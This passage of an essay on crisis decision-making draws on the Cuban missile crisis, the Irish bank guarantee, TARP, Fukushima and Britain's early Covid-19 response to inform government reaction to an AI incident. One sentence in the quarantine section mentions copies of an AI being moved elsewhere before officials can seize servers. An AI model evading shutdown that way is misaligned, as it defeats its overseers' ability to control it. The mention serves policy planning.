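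Kennedy returned on Saturday to a group that still disagreed. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs supported an air strike, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and CIA director John McCone supported variations of it. McNamara warned that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade. Four days of discussion had given him two worked-out plans and the main objections to each.

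The change came partly from better thinking and partly from the delay, which had altered the situation. On Tuesday McNamara had insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire. By Saturday intelligence officials reported that 16 were ready. McNamara's argument against a strike had grown stronger while the group talked, but Taylor could reply that waiting had been a mistake.

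### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The advisers could change their minds partly because hardly anyone else knew what they were discussing. On Tuesday McNamara guessed that they could keep the secret for about a week, and they kept it until Kennedy's television speech on Monday 22 October. Until then, Kennedy did not have to defend a first position in public or explain why he had dropped it. He kept to his normal schedule to avoid suspicion. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the cabinet meeting on the federal budget that he held on Thursday morning between missile briefings.

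Secrecy also limited the information the group had. Kennedy restricted the number of State Department officials who knew, which kept out people who might have had useful knowledge. Military commanders valued surprise over better photographs, so they opposed low-level reconnaissance flights, which might reveal that Washington had found the missiles.

After an AI incident, a cabinet could not count on having six days to deliberate in private, as Kennedy did in the missile crisis. The developer, its customers and outside security researchers might all notice the problem before ministers did, and users would certainly notice if their service stopped. Ministers would probably have to make a public statement before they had done much of their thinking, which could make it harder to change course.

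### The quarantine as a way of gaining time

Rusk preferred the word "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, while the Air Force prepared to strike if necessary. On Saturday Kennedy reasoned that if the quarantine began the next day, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether the Soviets were still working on the missiles, and could then decide what to do. The quarantine took effect on Wednesday 24 October.

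Kennedy also held some pressure in reserve. Under Secretary of State George Ball wanted to stop oil shipments from the start. Rusk objected that this would look like an attempt to bring down Castro rather than remove the missiles, and Kennedy preferred to put off the question for perhaps a week. He could therefore tighten the quarantine without starting a war, or lift it without irreparable damage, which makes it one of the clearest examples of an interim measure.

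The quarantine did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Kennedy expected about 50 to be ready by mid-December if he relied on the quarantine alone, and Taylor feared that the Soviets would hide them. The quarantine allowed time for negotiation, but each day of waiting made an air strike less likely to succeed. If negotiation had failed, the decision to wait might have looked like a serious mistake. Officials who suspend one feature of an AI service should similarly ask what may get worse while they wait. For example, somebody may move copies of the AI elsewhere before officials can seize the servers.

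### How the trade was settled

Zelikow and May note that Kennedy's advisers first met formally as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 23 October. The next day Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev proposed in a private letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with the group trying to work out how the two messages fitted together.

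McNamara had brought up a trade a week earlier, when he told the group that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy had agreed but wanted to wait until the Soviets raised the matter. Now, according to a summary published by the John F. Kennedy Library, he suggested talking to the Turks. He argued that most of the world would think Khrushchev's offer fair. Most of ExComm resisted, fearing that allies would feel betrayed.

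On the evening of 27 October 1962, Kennedy took about eight advisers into the Oval Office. They agreed that his brother Robert would tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Dillon, McCone, Taylor and Vice President Lyndon Johnson were not in the room. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba on the morning of 28 October. Soviet records suggest that he had already decided to give way when he heard about the promise, so the promise may have made his retreat easier without causing it.

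Kennedy made the final concession in the smaller meeting, without the full ExComm, which complicates the praise for the group. Bernstein observes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that most people have seen the crisis as Kennedy's triumph, with a week of "wide-ranging deliberations and careful planning". Fred Kaplan says in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories* that presidential aides, with Kennedy's permission, gave a columnist the early story that the Soviets had simply backed down. Because the trade was kept secret, people who wanted to learn from the crisis spent years studying an account that left it out.

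The praise also depends on starting the story on 16 October. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore a substantial share of the responsibility for the crisis. It had sponsored one invasion of Cuba and was still running a sabotage campaign there. On the afternoon of 16 October, between the first two discussions of the missiles, Robert Kennedy held a meeting about new sabotage. At the second discussion, President Kennedy said that the Bay of Pigs had been "really right", if only they had done it properly.

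### What the group did not know

On 20 October McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000, but there were more than 40,000. The group also did not know whether any nuclear warheads had arrived. The Soviets had brought warheads for the medium-range missiles, along with nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons, some of which they could have used against an invading army. On the first evening the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, had named a site at Bejucal as the best candidate for a warhead store, but said the evidence was inadequate. The historian Michael Dobbs later concluded that warheads were there.

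On Thursday McNamara told Kennedy that every plan of attack assumed the enemy had no operational nuclear weapons, and that the plans would have to change if there was any chance it did. That assumption was wrong, although the group had discussed it more openly than anyone had discussed the assumptions behind the Bay of Pigs.

On 27 October three events outside Kennedy's control could have led to war:

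- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, without permission from Moscow.
- Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.
- American ships dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. One crew member later claimed that the captain ordered the torpedo prepared before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other submariners dispute this.

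The former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who had favoured an air strike, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". McNamara later came to a similar view. They were surely right that Kennedy could not have prevented every accident, and the quarantine itself caused the confrontation with the submarine. But some decisions made him less dependent on luck. ExComm had earlier agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but when they did, Kennedy held back. An air strike on Cuba would have killed Soviet troops near nuclear weapons whose existence he could not confirm. The process probably improved the odds, though nobody can say by how much.

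### If Kennedy had had 48 hours

If the advisers had needed to decide by noon on Thursday 18 October, 48 hours after they first met, an air strike seems the most likely choice. This is an inference, but the recordings offer a fair amount of evidence for it. Kennedy had expected a strike from the start, the Joint Chiefs wanted one, and Thursday's photographs had just made the threat look larger. McNamara had also told the first meeting that the Air Force could attack within hours if absolutely necessary.

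If the group had decided earlier in the week, it would also have lacked some of its best reasons for choosing the quarantine. The advisers did not write and criticise the full plans until Friday. McNamara supported the quarantine by citing an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to break a blockade, and that estimate is dated Saturday. Kennedy said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. His remark is consistent with the tapes, though it also made his eventual decision look good.

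There are reasons to doubt this inference. The Joint Chiefs preferred doing nothing to the small strike Kennedy favored, so he would have had to overrule them or accept a much bigger attack. People also talk differently when they know they have time, and with a real deadline, the advisers might have examined the consequences on Tuesday afternoon. McNamara had proposed the blockade by Tuesday evening, about seven hours after the first meeting began. Kennedy could have ordered it on Thursday as a holding measure and left the harder choice between bombing and bargaining for the following week.

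## What inquiries found on the bank rescues of 2008 and Fukushima

Kennedy had six days in the Cuban missile crisis to make a choice that was mostly political and military. On 29 September 2008, Irish ministers had one night to decide what to do about six banks, and the right answer depended on what the banks' property loans were worth. American officials that autumn and Japanese ministers in March 2011 also had to settle technical questions quickly. Official inquiries later examined all three cases. Investigators could question the participants and obtain internal papers, but they judged the decisions knowing how badly things had gone.

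### Ireland's night of the guarantee

Irish banks had lent heavily for property and relied on short-term borrowing from abroad. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, foreign lenders became reluctant to renew their loans. The weakest large bank was Anglo Irish Bank, whose shares fell from €4.28 on Friday 26 September to €2.30 on Monday 29 September, according to *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010).

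A bank is illiquid if it cannot find the cash to repay lenders today, and insolvent if its assets are worth less than its debts. Suppose a bank owes €90 and holds loans worth €100. If frightened lenders demand their money, a state guarantee may calm them and cost nothing, because the loans will eventually bring in enough to repay everyone. But if the loans are worth only €70, the same guarantee leaves the state with a €20 shortfall to cover.

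The prime minister, Brian Cowen, chaired a meeting in his office that began early that evening. *Chapter 7* of the report by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis lists 12 people who attended all or part of the meeting, including the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, the attorney general, and the heads of the central bank and the financial regulator. The chairmen and chief executives of the two biggest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, joined from 9.30.

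Brendan McDonagh, a director of the agency that managed the state's debt, spent the night in the next room with a colleague. Nobody asked them in before the decision, although McDonagh distrusted Anglo's business and would have pressed for the state to take it over. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official who also favoured nationalising Anglo, told ministers of the agency's objection, but they could not question the people who had studied the matter.

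The regulator advised that all six banks were solvent and only short of cash. According to the Joint Committee, this advice was based on a hurried analysis by the accountants PwC, who relied on information from the banks' managers. The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry*, a summary of the committee's findings, adds that the authorities had commissioned no independent in-depth examination of the banks before September.

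During a break, Cowen telephoned an economist on the central bank's board, who told him to keep any guarantee short. He then talked privately with Lenihan and returned with a decision to guarantee all six banks and leave Anglo in private hands. A later central bank governor testified that Lenihan had said he was overruled, but others who worked with Lenihan doubted it. Officials telephoned the rest of the cabinet between about 1.20 and 1.50 in the morning. Cowen later accepted that he should have called a proper meeting, even at six o'clock.

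The guarantee grew during the night. A draft announcement from the central bank, which reached the finance ministry's team at 9.11 pm, covered deposits and lending between banks for six months. The final version lasted two years and also covered most of the banks' bonds, including dated subordinated debt, whose holders accept a greater risk of loss than ordinary bondholders. *Misjudging Risk*, Nyberg's report for another official inquiry, puts the total guaranteed at €375 billion, well over twice Ireland's annual national product.

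Nobody took official minutes, so much of this account depends on what witnesses remembered years later. They disagreed about whether the bankers had brought a written proposal. The AIB men said they left believing the guarantee covered four banks, while the Bank of Ireland men were sure it covered six.

The bankers asked officials to remove from the draft announcement a statement that all the banks were solvent, and the final version did not mention solvency. AIB's chairman later told the committee that "we didn't think some of them were solvent". The Irish Times' *Culpability for collapse extended to politicians, media and investors* reports that Nyberg nevertheless said he believed the main banks had described a temporary cash problem in good faith. The bankers may well have been honest about their own position and doubtful about their rivals'. Either way, the request should have worried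 ministers, and it gave them a reason to ask the bankers which banks they doubted and why.

### What officials had prepared

The finance ministry had considered guarantees months before that night. The Joint Committee's *Chapter 6* describes a 22-page ministry paper of January 2008 that covered emergency lending, guarantees and nationalisation, as well as what to do if nobody could tell whether a bank was illiquid or insolvent. The ministry and the central bank disagreed about the paper, and it remained an unfinished draft. In February the ministry said in a presentation that open-ended guarantees were not part of the toolkit for managing a crisis, because they could cost taxpayers too much.

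Officials also rehearsed a crisis one afternoon in December 2007, but the scenario involved a single borrower in distress. The central bank had a crisis manual but, according to Honohan and colleagues, hardly used it because the procedures were cumbersome and involved too many people. A draft law to nationalise a bank was almost ready. A central bank paper from June 2008 discussed nationalisation and a private takeover but gave little detail about how a guarantee would work.

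So Ireland had thought least about the option it chose. Honohan and colleagues found no attempt to estimate what the guarantee might cost and no papers comparing the alternatives in figures. The government's adviser, the investment bank Merrill Lynch, had given it a memo on the options the day before, which warned that a broad guarantee might raise the state's own borrowing costs.

### Whether a run was hours away

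Defenders of the guarantee say there was no time for anything better. Nyberg accepts that at least one bank was likely to default the next morning. Honohan and colleagues argue that a disorderly collapse of Anglo would probably have left the other main banks without cash within days, and that closing most of the banking system would have done catastrophic damage to the economy. Honohan was governor of the central bank when he led this inquiry, but he had not been in charge in 2008 and criticised the central bank freely.

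The Joint Committee, however, found that the central bank had arranged enough emergency support for every bank to open on 30 September without defaulting. John Hurley, the governor in 2008, agreed that Anglo would have opened, but he feared that news of the emergency lending would leak and start a run on all the Irish banks. A year earlier, depositors had queued to withdraw their money from the British bank Northern Rock after its emergency loan became public.

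Events in Belgium that week give some idea of what waiting would have involved. Three governments announced a rescue of the bank Fortis over the weekend of 27–28 September, but on the Monday its shares fell sharply and lenders kept withdrawing money. Honohan and colleagues report that by Friday 3 October Fortis had drawn €61 billion in emergency central bank loans, which kept it open until the governments agreed a second rescue. Hurley was right that a first measure might fail to reassure the markets. But Fortis also shows that a bank can survive such a failure if central banks will lend on an enormous scale.

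An interim measure was probably possible in Dublin. Emergency loans might have kept Anglo open until the weekend, when nationalising it would have been easier. Honohan and Nyberg both think a temporary measure deserved more consideration, although Nyberg stresses that it also carried serious risks. The claim that a run was close is convincing, but it is a stronger argument for acting that night than for guaranteeing everything for two years.

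The guarantee passes the test of feasibility, since the government announced it before markets opened and money soon flowed back into the banks. It does less well on the other four tests of coherent technical policy:

- **Right target.** It stopped the loss of cash but did nothing about the bad loans that had frightened lenders.
- **Adequate instrument.** It was strong enough, but broader than it needed to be. Holders of existing long-term bonds could not withdraw their money that week, so covering them did not help to stop a run. Honohan and colleagues knew of no other government guarantee in the crisis that covered subordinated debt.
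- **Consistency across agencies.** Irish bodies acted together, but the guarantee drew deposits from other countries' banks and pushed their governments towards guarantees of their own. Honohan and colleagues say that Dublin informed the European Central Bank before the announcement. The bank's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, said he had learned of it from the media.
- **A way to revise it.** It had an end date but no practical way of narrowing the promise sooner. The guarantee became legally effective only on 29 October, yet Cardiff thought that Ireland had passed the point of no return long before, because investors had already sent billions on the strength of the announcement.

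The later attempt to share losses with bondholders also failed. According to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*, the debt agency drew up a plan to recover €9.1 billion from them, but the European Central Bank threatened to cut off emergency lending if Ireland went ahead.

By May 2010 Honohan and colleagues put the cost of the bailout at more than 15 per cent of a year's GDP. The Irish Times' *What the bankers knew on the night of the bank guarantee* later put it at €64 billion. The state would have paid part of this under any rescue, because the banks had already made the losses. Honohan and colleagues think that nationalising Anglo at once, instead of in January 2009, would probably have made little difference to the total. Leaving subordinated debt out of the guarantee would have saved some money, though those bondholders had lost €5.1 billion by 2010 by selling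 bonds back to the banks at a discount.

### From buying bad assets to injecting capital

During the Dublin meeting, an adviser brought news that the American Congress had rejected its own government's bank rescue. On 19 September the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had proposed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, a plan to spend up to $700 billion on mortgage-related securities that were hard to value. His first draft ran to about three pages and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a longer, amended version on 29 September, and Congress passed a further revision on 3 October. On 14 October Paulson announced that he would use $250 billion to buy shares in banks instead. On 12 November he said that he no longer intended to buy the securities.

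An invented example shows why he had reason to change. A bank has $100 in assets on its books and $96 in debts, which leaves $4 in capital to absorb losses. Its assets include mortgage securities that it values at $10 but could sell for only $6.

| What the government does | What it spends | Bank's capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the securities at the market price | $6 | Nothing, because the sale reveals a loss of $4 |
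| Buys the securities at the bank's own valuation | $10 | $4, which is a hidden gift from taxpayers |
| Buys new shares and leaves the securities with the bank | $6 | $6, even after the bank admits its loss |

Buying assets from a bank gives it cash but repairs its capital only if the government overpays. Treasury would also have had to design auctions for thousands of different securities. Buying shares was quicker and gave the bank more protection for each dollar. On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and offered them all the same terms, which they accepted that day.

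Paulson had opposed this approach only three weeks earlier, when he told senators that putting capital into banks was what governments did after a failure. The change was less improvised than this suggests. A Treasury contingency memo from April 2008, known as "Break the Glass", had preferred asset purchases but listed buying shares as an alternative. The law Congress passed let the secretary buy any financial instrument he judged necessary for stability, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Two more large banks had got into severe trouble since the first proposal, and on 8 October Britain had announced its own plan to buy bank shares.

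The change was sound but badly explained. Officials found a better way to reach the same goal before they had spent any of the money, but they had presented the programme to Congress and the public as something else, so the reversal looked like panic or bad faith. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis, did criticise the wider response. It concluded in 2011 that the government had been ill prepared and that its inconsistent treatment of failing firms had added to uncertainty and panic. The government had helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, let Lehman fail in September and rescued the insurer AIG a day later.

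Other official reviews found faults in the share purchases. The Congressional Oversight Panel estimated in February 2009 that Treasury had paid about $254 billion for investments worth $176 billion. The programme's special inspector general found that officials had publicly called the first nine banks healthy while privately worrying about some of them. Citigroup, one of the nine, needed another $20 billion within weeks.

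TARP still does better than the Irish guarantee on most of the five tests. Its second version addressed the banks' shortage of capital with an instrument that officials could use within days, and Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced their measures together. Congress released the money in stages and created bodies to oversee the spending. The bank share purchases eventually returned more than they cost, partly because the economy recovered. The profit is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than the decision to drop a plan that was not going to work in time.

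The House vote may even have helped. It frightened markets and increased the pressure in Dublin, but the extra days allowed more scrutiny and led to a law that left more room to change course.

### The prime minister's office at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted. Two official bodies reported on the response in July 2012. The Diet, Japan's parliament, had appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, and the government had set up an investigation committee under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer.

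Japan's emergency plan assigned much of the local response to a centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake crippled the centre's communications and the building had no filters against radioactive dust, so the staff had to leave on 15 March. Prime Minister Naoto Kan and a few ministers directed much of the response from the fifth floor of his office in Tokyo. Ministry officials had gathered in a crisis centre in the basement, and Hatamura's committee found that the two groups shared too little information.

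Prime Minister Naoto Kan took a close interest in technical details. On the morning of 12 March 2011 he flew to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, partly to find out why workers had not yet released steam from reactor 1 to lower the pressure. They were already trying, but they had no electricity to open the valves and radiation was rising. The Diet's commission concluded that Kan's visit and his office's direct calls to the plant took up the managers' time and confused the chain of command.

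The confusion was at its worst in the dispute over seawater that evening. The plant had run short of fresh water, and at 5.55 pm the economy minister ordered TEPCO to use seawater. Soon afterwards Kan asked his advisers whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, said the chance was not zero. Workers began pumping at 7.04. About 20 minutes later Ichiro Takekuro, TEPCO's representative in Kan's office, phoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because Kan had not yet approved.

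Kan had asked a question and had not ordered a halt, but Takekuro treated the unfinished discussion as a refusal, and TEPCO's headquarters supported him. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to ignore what he was about to say, then loudly ordered the pumping to stop so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. The pumping continued, and Kan approved it about half an hour after the call.

This was a clear failure of consistency, and only a subordinate's deception kept a harmful order from taking effect. TEPCO's later studies suggest that much of the water leaked into other pipes before it reached the reactor, so a pause might have mattered less than everyone assumed. Nobody knew that on the night, so it would be unfair to judge Takekuro's call by it.

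Kan had stronger reasons to intervene than this episode suggests. The head of the nuclear regulator was an economist by training and could not answer basic technical questions. Madarame assured Kan that reactor 1 would not suffer a hydrogen explosion, and hours later its building exploded. Kan's office learned about the explosion from television before TEPCO explained it. The regulator's inspectors had left the site.

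On the night of 14 March, ministers also thought TEPCO's president was asking to withdraw everyone from the plant. Kan refused, went to the company's headquarters before dawn and set up a joint office there. The Diet's commission found that TEPCO had never planned a full withdrawal, and Hatamura's committee could not establish that it had. But even if ministers misunderstood, the president's unclear messages gave them good reason to worry. The joint office at least put officials in the same room as the people receiving reports from the plant, which they had needed since the first day.

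Kan's government probably had to intervene, because only it could clear roads, send troops or order evacuations. But it also intervened in some decisions it should have left to others. Yoshida, for example, was much better placed to decide which water to pump.

### Zones, forecasts and the worst case

The government widened the danger zone several times.

| When | What the government told residents | What had changed |
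|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 9.23 pm | Leave within 3 km and stay indoors out to 10 km | Reactor cooling had failed. |
| 12 March, 5.44 am | Leave within 10 km | Pressure was rising in reactor 1. |
| 12 March, 6.25 pm | Leave within 20 km | Reactor 1's building had exploded. |
| 15 March, 11 am | Stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | There had been more explosions and a large release. |
| 25 March | Consider leaving the 20–30 km area | Supplies were no longer reaching people indoors. |
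| 22 April | Leave contaminated areas beyond 20 km within about a month | Measurements had shown high radiation to the north-west. |

Revising an order as conditions change satisfies the fifth test, and early action reduced many people's exposure to radiation. But the repeated changes forced some families to move several times. Evacuation was less feasible for people who could not travel easily. The Diet's commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and care homes in the 20-kilometre zone, after evacuations that often lacked suitable vehicles, medical staff or a place to take them.

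Circular evacuation zones were also crude, because wind and rain spread radiation unevenly. Japan had a computer system for forecasting that spread, called SPEEDI, but the instruments that should have supplied it with data on the plant's releases had lost power. Operators ran the forecasts anyway with an assumed release, which could show the likely direction but not the dose. Some results reached the basement of the prime minister's office, but nobody passed them to Kan, and the government did not publish a SPEEDI map until 23 March. By then, many people from the town of Namie had taken refuge to the north-west, where much of the radiation fell.

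The two inquiries disagreed about how useful the incomplete forecasts would have been. Hatamura's committee thought they could have helped people choose when and in which direction to leave. The Diet's commission doubted that they were reliable enough to determine the first evacuations. Both could be right, since a forecast too unreliable for setting an evacuation boundary can still help a mayor choose an escape route.

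The delay in evacuating areas beyond the 20-kilometre zone is harder to excuse. On the evening of 15 March, a ministry team measured 330 microsieverts an hour in part of Namie outside the zone. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive a typical year's natural background dose in seven or eight hours. The government did not formally order people to leave the worst of these areas until more than five weeks later.

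Kan did not ask for a worst-case study until 22 March. Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, delivered it three days later. He found that if another explosion drove workers away and the pools of used fuel overheated, compulsory relocation might extend to 170 kilometres from the plant and voluntary relocation to 250, which would include Tokyo. The government kept the study secret for months.

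If ministers had asked for the study on the first day, they might have had it by 14 or 15 March, in time to decide which pools to protect first. It would not necessarily have improved the evacuation orders. On 16 March American officials advised their citizens to stay 80 kilometres away, partly because they wrongly believed that the pool at reactor 4 had run dry.

### What more time would have told them

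Extra days would have given decision-makers in the 2008 bank rescues and at Fukushima some of the information they lacked, but not all of it. Inquiries tend to blame haste for everything decision-makers did not know.

| What decision-makers did not know | Would a few more days have helped? |
|---|---|
| How much the Irish banks would lose | No. After weeks of further work, PwC still reported that all six were solvent. |
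| Which Irish bonds the guarantee needed to cover | Yes. A few hours with debt specialists might have been enough. |
| Whether Europe would act together | Yes. Euro-area leaders agreed on a common approach on 12 October. |
| What the American securities were worth | Probably not, but buying shares made the answer less urgent. |
| The condition of the Japanese reactor cores | No. Radiation kept people out, and many details took years to establish. |
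| Which way the radiation might spread | They did not need to wait, because rough forecasts already existed. |
| How bad the accident could become | Yes. The study took three days once Kan had asked for it. |

The Irish losses are the most important entry. Nyberg reports that in November 2008 the central bank and the regulator assured the government that the banks would stay solvent through to 2011. They were still relying on management information and on assumptions they admitted were questionable. In the earlier model of delay, the speed of learning here was close to zero, so ministers could have waited a month and been almost as wrong about the loans. Only an independent examination before the crisis, with access to the loan files, could have given them a much better answer on the night.

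If a government had only the developer's own tests to go on after an AI incident, spending another week asking the company to confirm them would add just as little information. Ministers would do better to choose a measure that would still make sense if the developer were wrong.

In the cases of the radiation forecasts and McDonagh's wait outside Cowen's office, useful information was already in the building, but the people deciding either did not receive it or heard it second-hand. Neither case involved haste or missing knowledge. Fixing this problem takes minutes, but someone in the room has to know which people and data are available elsewhere in the building.

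## Cabinets and scientific advice in the Covid-19 pandemic

Covid-19 gave British ministers far more time to decide than the Irish cabinet had in 2008. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), made up of outside scientists and officials, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered people to stay at home. Nearly nine weeks was long enough to consult widely and to develop and criticise several options, but the government left most of this until the last ten days.

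A public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a former appeal judge, has examined how ministers used that time. Its report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), covers the UK government, which made the rules for England, and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her verdict on all four was "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She heard oral evidence from 166 witnesses, but they all knew by then how the first wave had gone.

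### What ministers knew, and when

| Date in 2020 | What ministers or their advisers learned | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 January | SAGE met as a precaution. | The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the first meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee. |
| February | In the planners' worst case, 80 per cent of people would catch the virus. | It traced and isolated individual cases. |
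| 2–3 March | The virus had begun to spread within Britain. | Johnson chaired COBR for the first time, and the government published a plan to contain the virus and then delay its spread. |
| 10–12 March | SAGE thought Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy. | It asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week and stopped most testing outside hospitals. |
| 13 March | There were several times more cases than SAGE had estimated. | It began to reconsider its strategy. |
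| 16 March | Modellers at Imperial College London warned that milder measures could still leave about 250,000 dead. | It advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. |
| 23 March | Infections were still rising steeply. | It imposed the lockdown. |

In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February "a lost month". Ministers had heard the worst case but did not act as if it might happen. The report's *'In Brief' summary* attributes this partly to misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. Testing was also too limited to show how far the virus had spread, so a low count of confirmed cases was easy to mistake for a low number of infections.

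This failure came from too little pressure. In conflict theory's terms, ministers saw no serious risk in carrying on as they were, much as Israel's ministers did in the first days of October 1973. In *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*, the journalist Ben Ireland (2025) notes that Johnson did not chair COBR until 2 March. An earlier meeting might have achieved little by itself, but having the prime minister in the chair usually makes departments check whether their assurances are true.

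### The fear that people would tire

The government first aimed to slow the epidemic so that hospitals could cope. Its advisers worried that people would follow severe restrictions only for a limited time, so restrictions imposed too early might collapse just as infections peaked. The virus would then return among the many people who had not yet caught it. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the advisers wanted to hold restrictions back until nearer the peak, and did not change their minds until the weekend of 14–15 March.

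In *Behavioral Fatigue*, Harvey (2020) tried to find out where the idea that the public would tire of restrictions came from. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, used it at a press conference on 9 March, when he warned of the risk "if we go too early", but no person, advisory group or department had admitted to being the source. SAGE had a subgroup of behavioural scientists, and the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had other behavioural teams. Hallett found that this arrangement fragmented the advice and left nobody accountable for it. On 16 March more than 600 behavioural scientists published an open letter asking to see the government's evidence.

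Reicher and Drury argue in *Pandemic fatigue?* that people who broke the rules mostly did so for practical reasons rather than because their willpower had run out. Both had advised the government as behavioural scientists, so they had some reason to distance their field from the claim about willpower. Later surveys in several countries did find that social distancing declined slightly over several months, but such a gradual decline is a poor reason to postpone restrictions when infections are doubling every few days.

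It was reasonable to ask how long people would comply, but it was a mistake to let the timing of the whole strategy depend on an answer that nobody had tested and nobody would endorse. After an AI incident, ministers may similarly hear that businesses will not tolerate losing a service for more than a day. They should ask who said so and how that person knows.

### The reversal in mid-March

The strategy also depended on Britain being several weeks from the peak. On 13 March SAGE recorded that its data were five to seven days behind and that there were more cases than it had expected. If an epidemic doubles every three and a half days, a week-old count shows only a quarter of the current cases. Hospitals would therefore run out of beds much sooner than the plan assumed.

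Some scientists had been uneasy before this. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *22 November 2023* (2023), a hearing transcript, describes an email that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial modellers, sent to a Downing Street adviser on 10 March. He attached a paper on when to impose restrictions and was extremely keen that Johnson should see and understand it. The email suggests that he did not trust the normal route to the prime minister.

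The government abandoned its strategy within about three days of receiving the new figures, even though ministers had just defended it in public. This quick reversal counts against the idea that a threatened group always clings to its first answer. But the restrictions of 16 March were still voluntary. BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a warning from the eve of the lockdown that shopping areas were busy and that Londoners either found the message unclear or ignored it.

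Hallett rejects the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong, because by 23 March all four governments had clear and compelling advice to impose one. She objects that nobody had considered a mandatory lockdown until it was unavoidable, when it was too late to prepare for one. None of the four governments had studied its effects on schoolchildren or vulnerable people closely enough. They also had no plan for ending it, so the decision failed the test of having a way to revise it.

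### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's best-known finding is that a lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts this at 48 per cent of first-wave deaths.

The figure comes from Ferguson's team at Imperial, which built a model of how the virus passed between age groups in each English region and adjusted it until it reproduced the recorded hospital admissions, deaths and antibody tests. From this, the team estimated how much transmission fell after each change in policy. They then ran the model again with the effect of the lockdown starting a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives, even if the model's assumptions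 are right.

The model's central estimate, that acting a week earlier would have prevented 48 per cent of deaths, seems plausible on a rough check. If infections had kept doubling every three and a half days, they would have quadrupled in that week, and earlier action would have prevented three-quarters of the deaths. The 48 per cent figure implies slightly less than one doubling, probably because many people had already begun to stay at home.

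GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports an objection by the Oxford researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that the summary gives a single number without its range. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and inferred that fatal infections were probably falling before 23 March. If so, the legal order did less than the Imperial model assumes, and imposing it earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates. But this would strengthen Hallett's other claim, that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

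The estimate also stops in July. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus and died the following winter, although vaccination began in December and improved the chances of survival for anyone who had avoided infection until then. The estimate leaves out the harm an extra week of lockdown would have done. It is good evidence that delay caused deaths, but the number of deaths is much less certain.

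### Why the scientists agreed

The inquiry's first report, in 2024, had already called groupthink a "systemic flaw" in Britain's pandemic planning, which had concentrated on influenza. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* describes groupthink as people in a group thinking about things in the same way. This definition is much looser than Janis's theory and covers any group that agrees, even one that agrees because the evidence is overwhelming.

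Advisers may agree because they are reluctant to contradict one another, because they all use the same data, or because the question leaves little room for disagreement. These causes need different remedies, and the British record contains some evidence on each.

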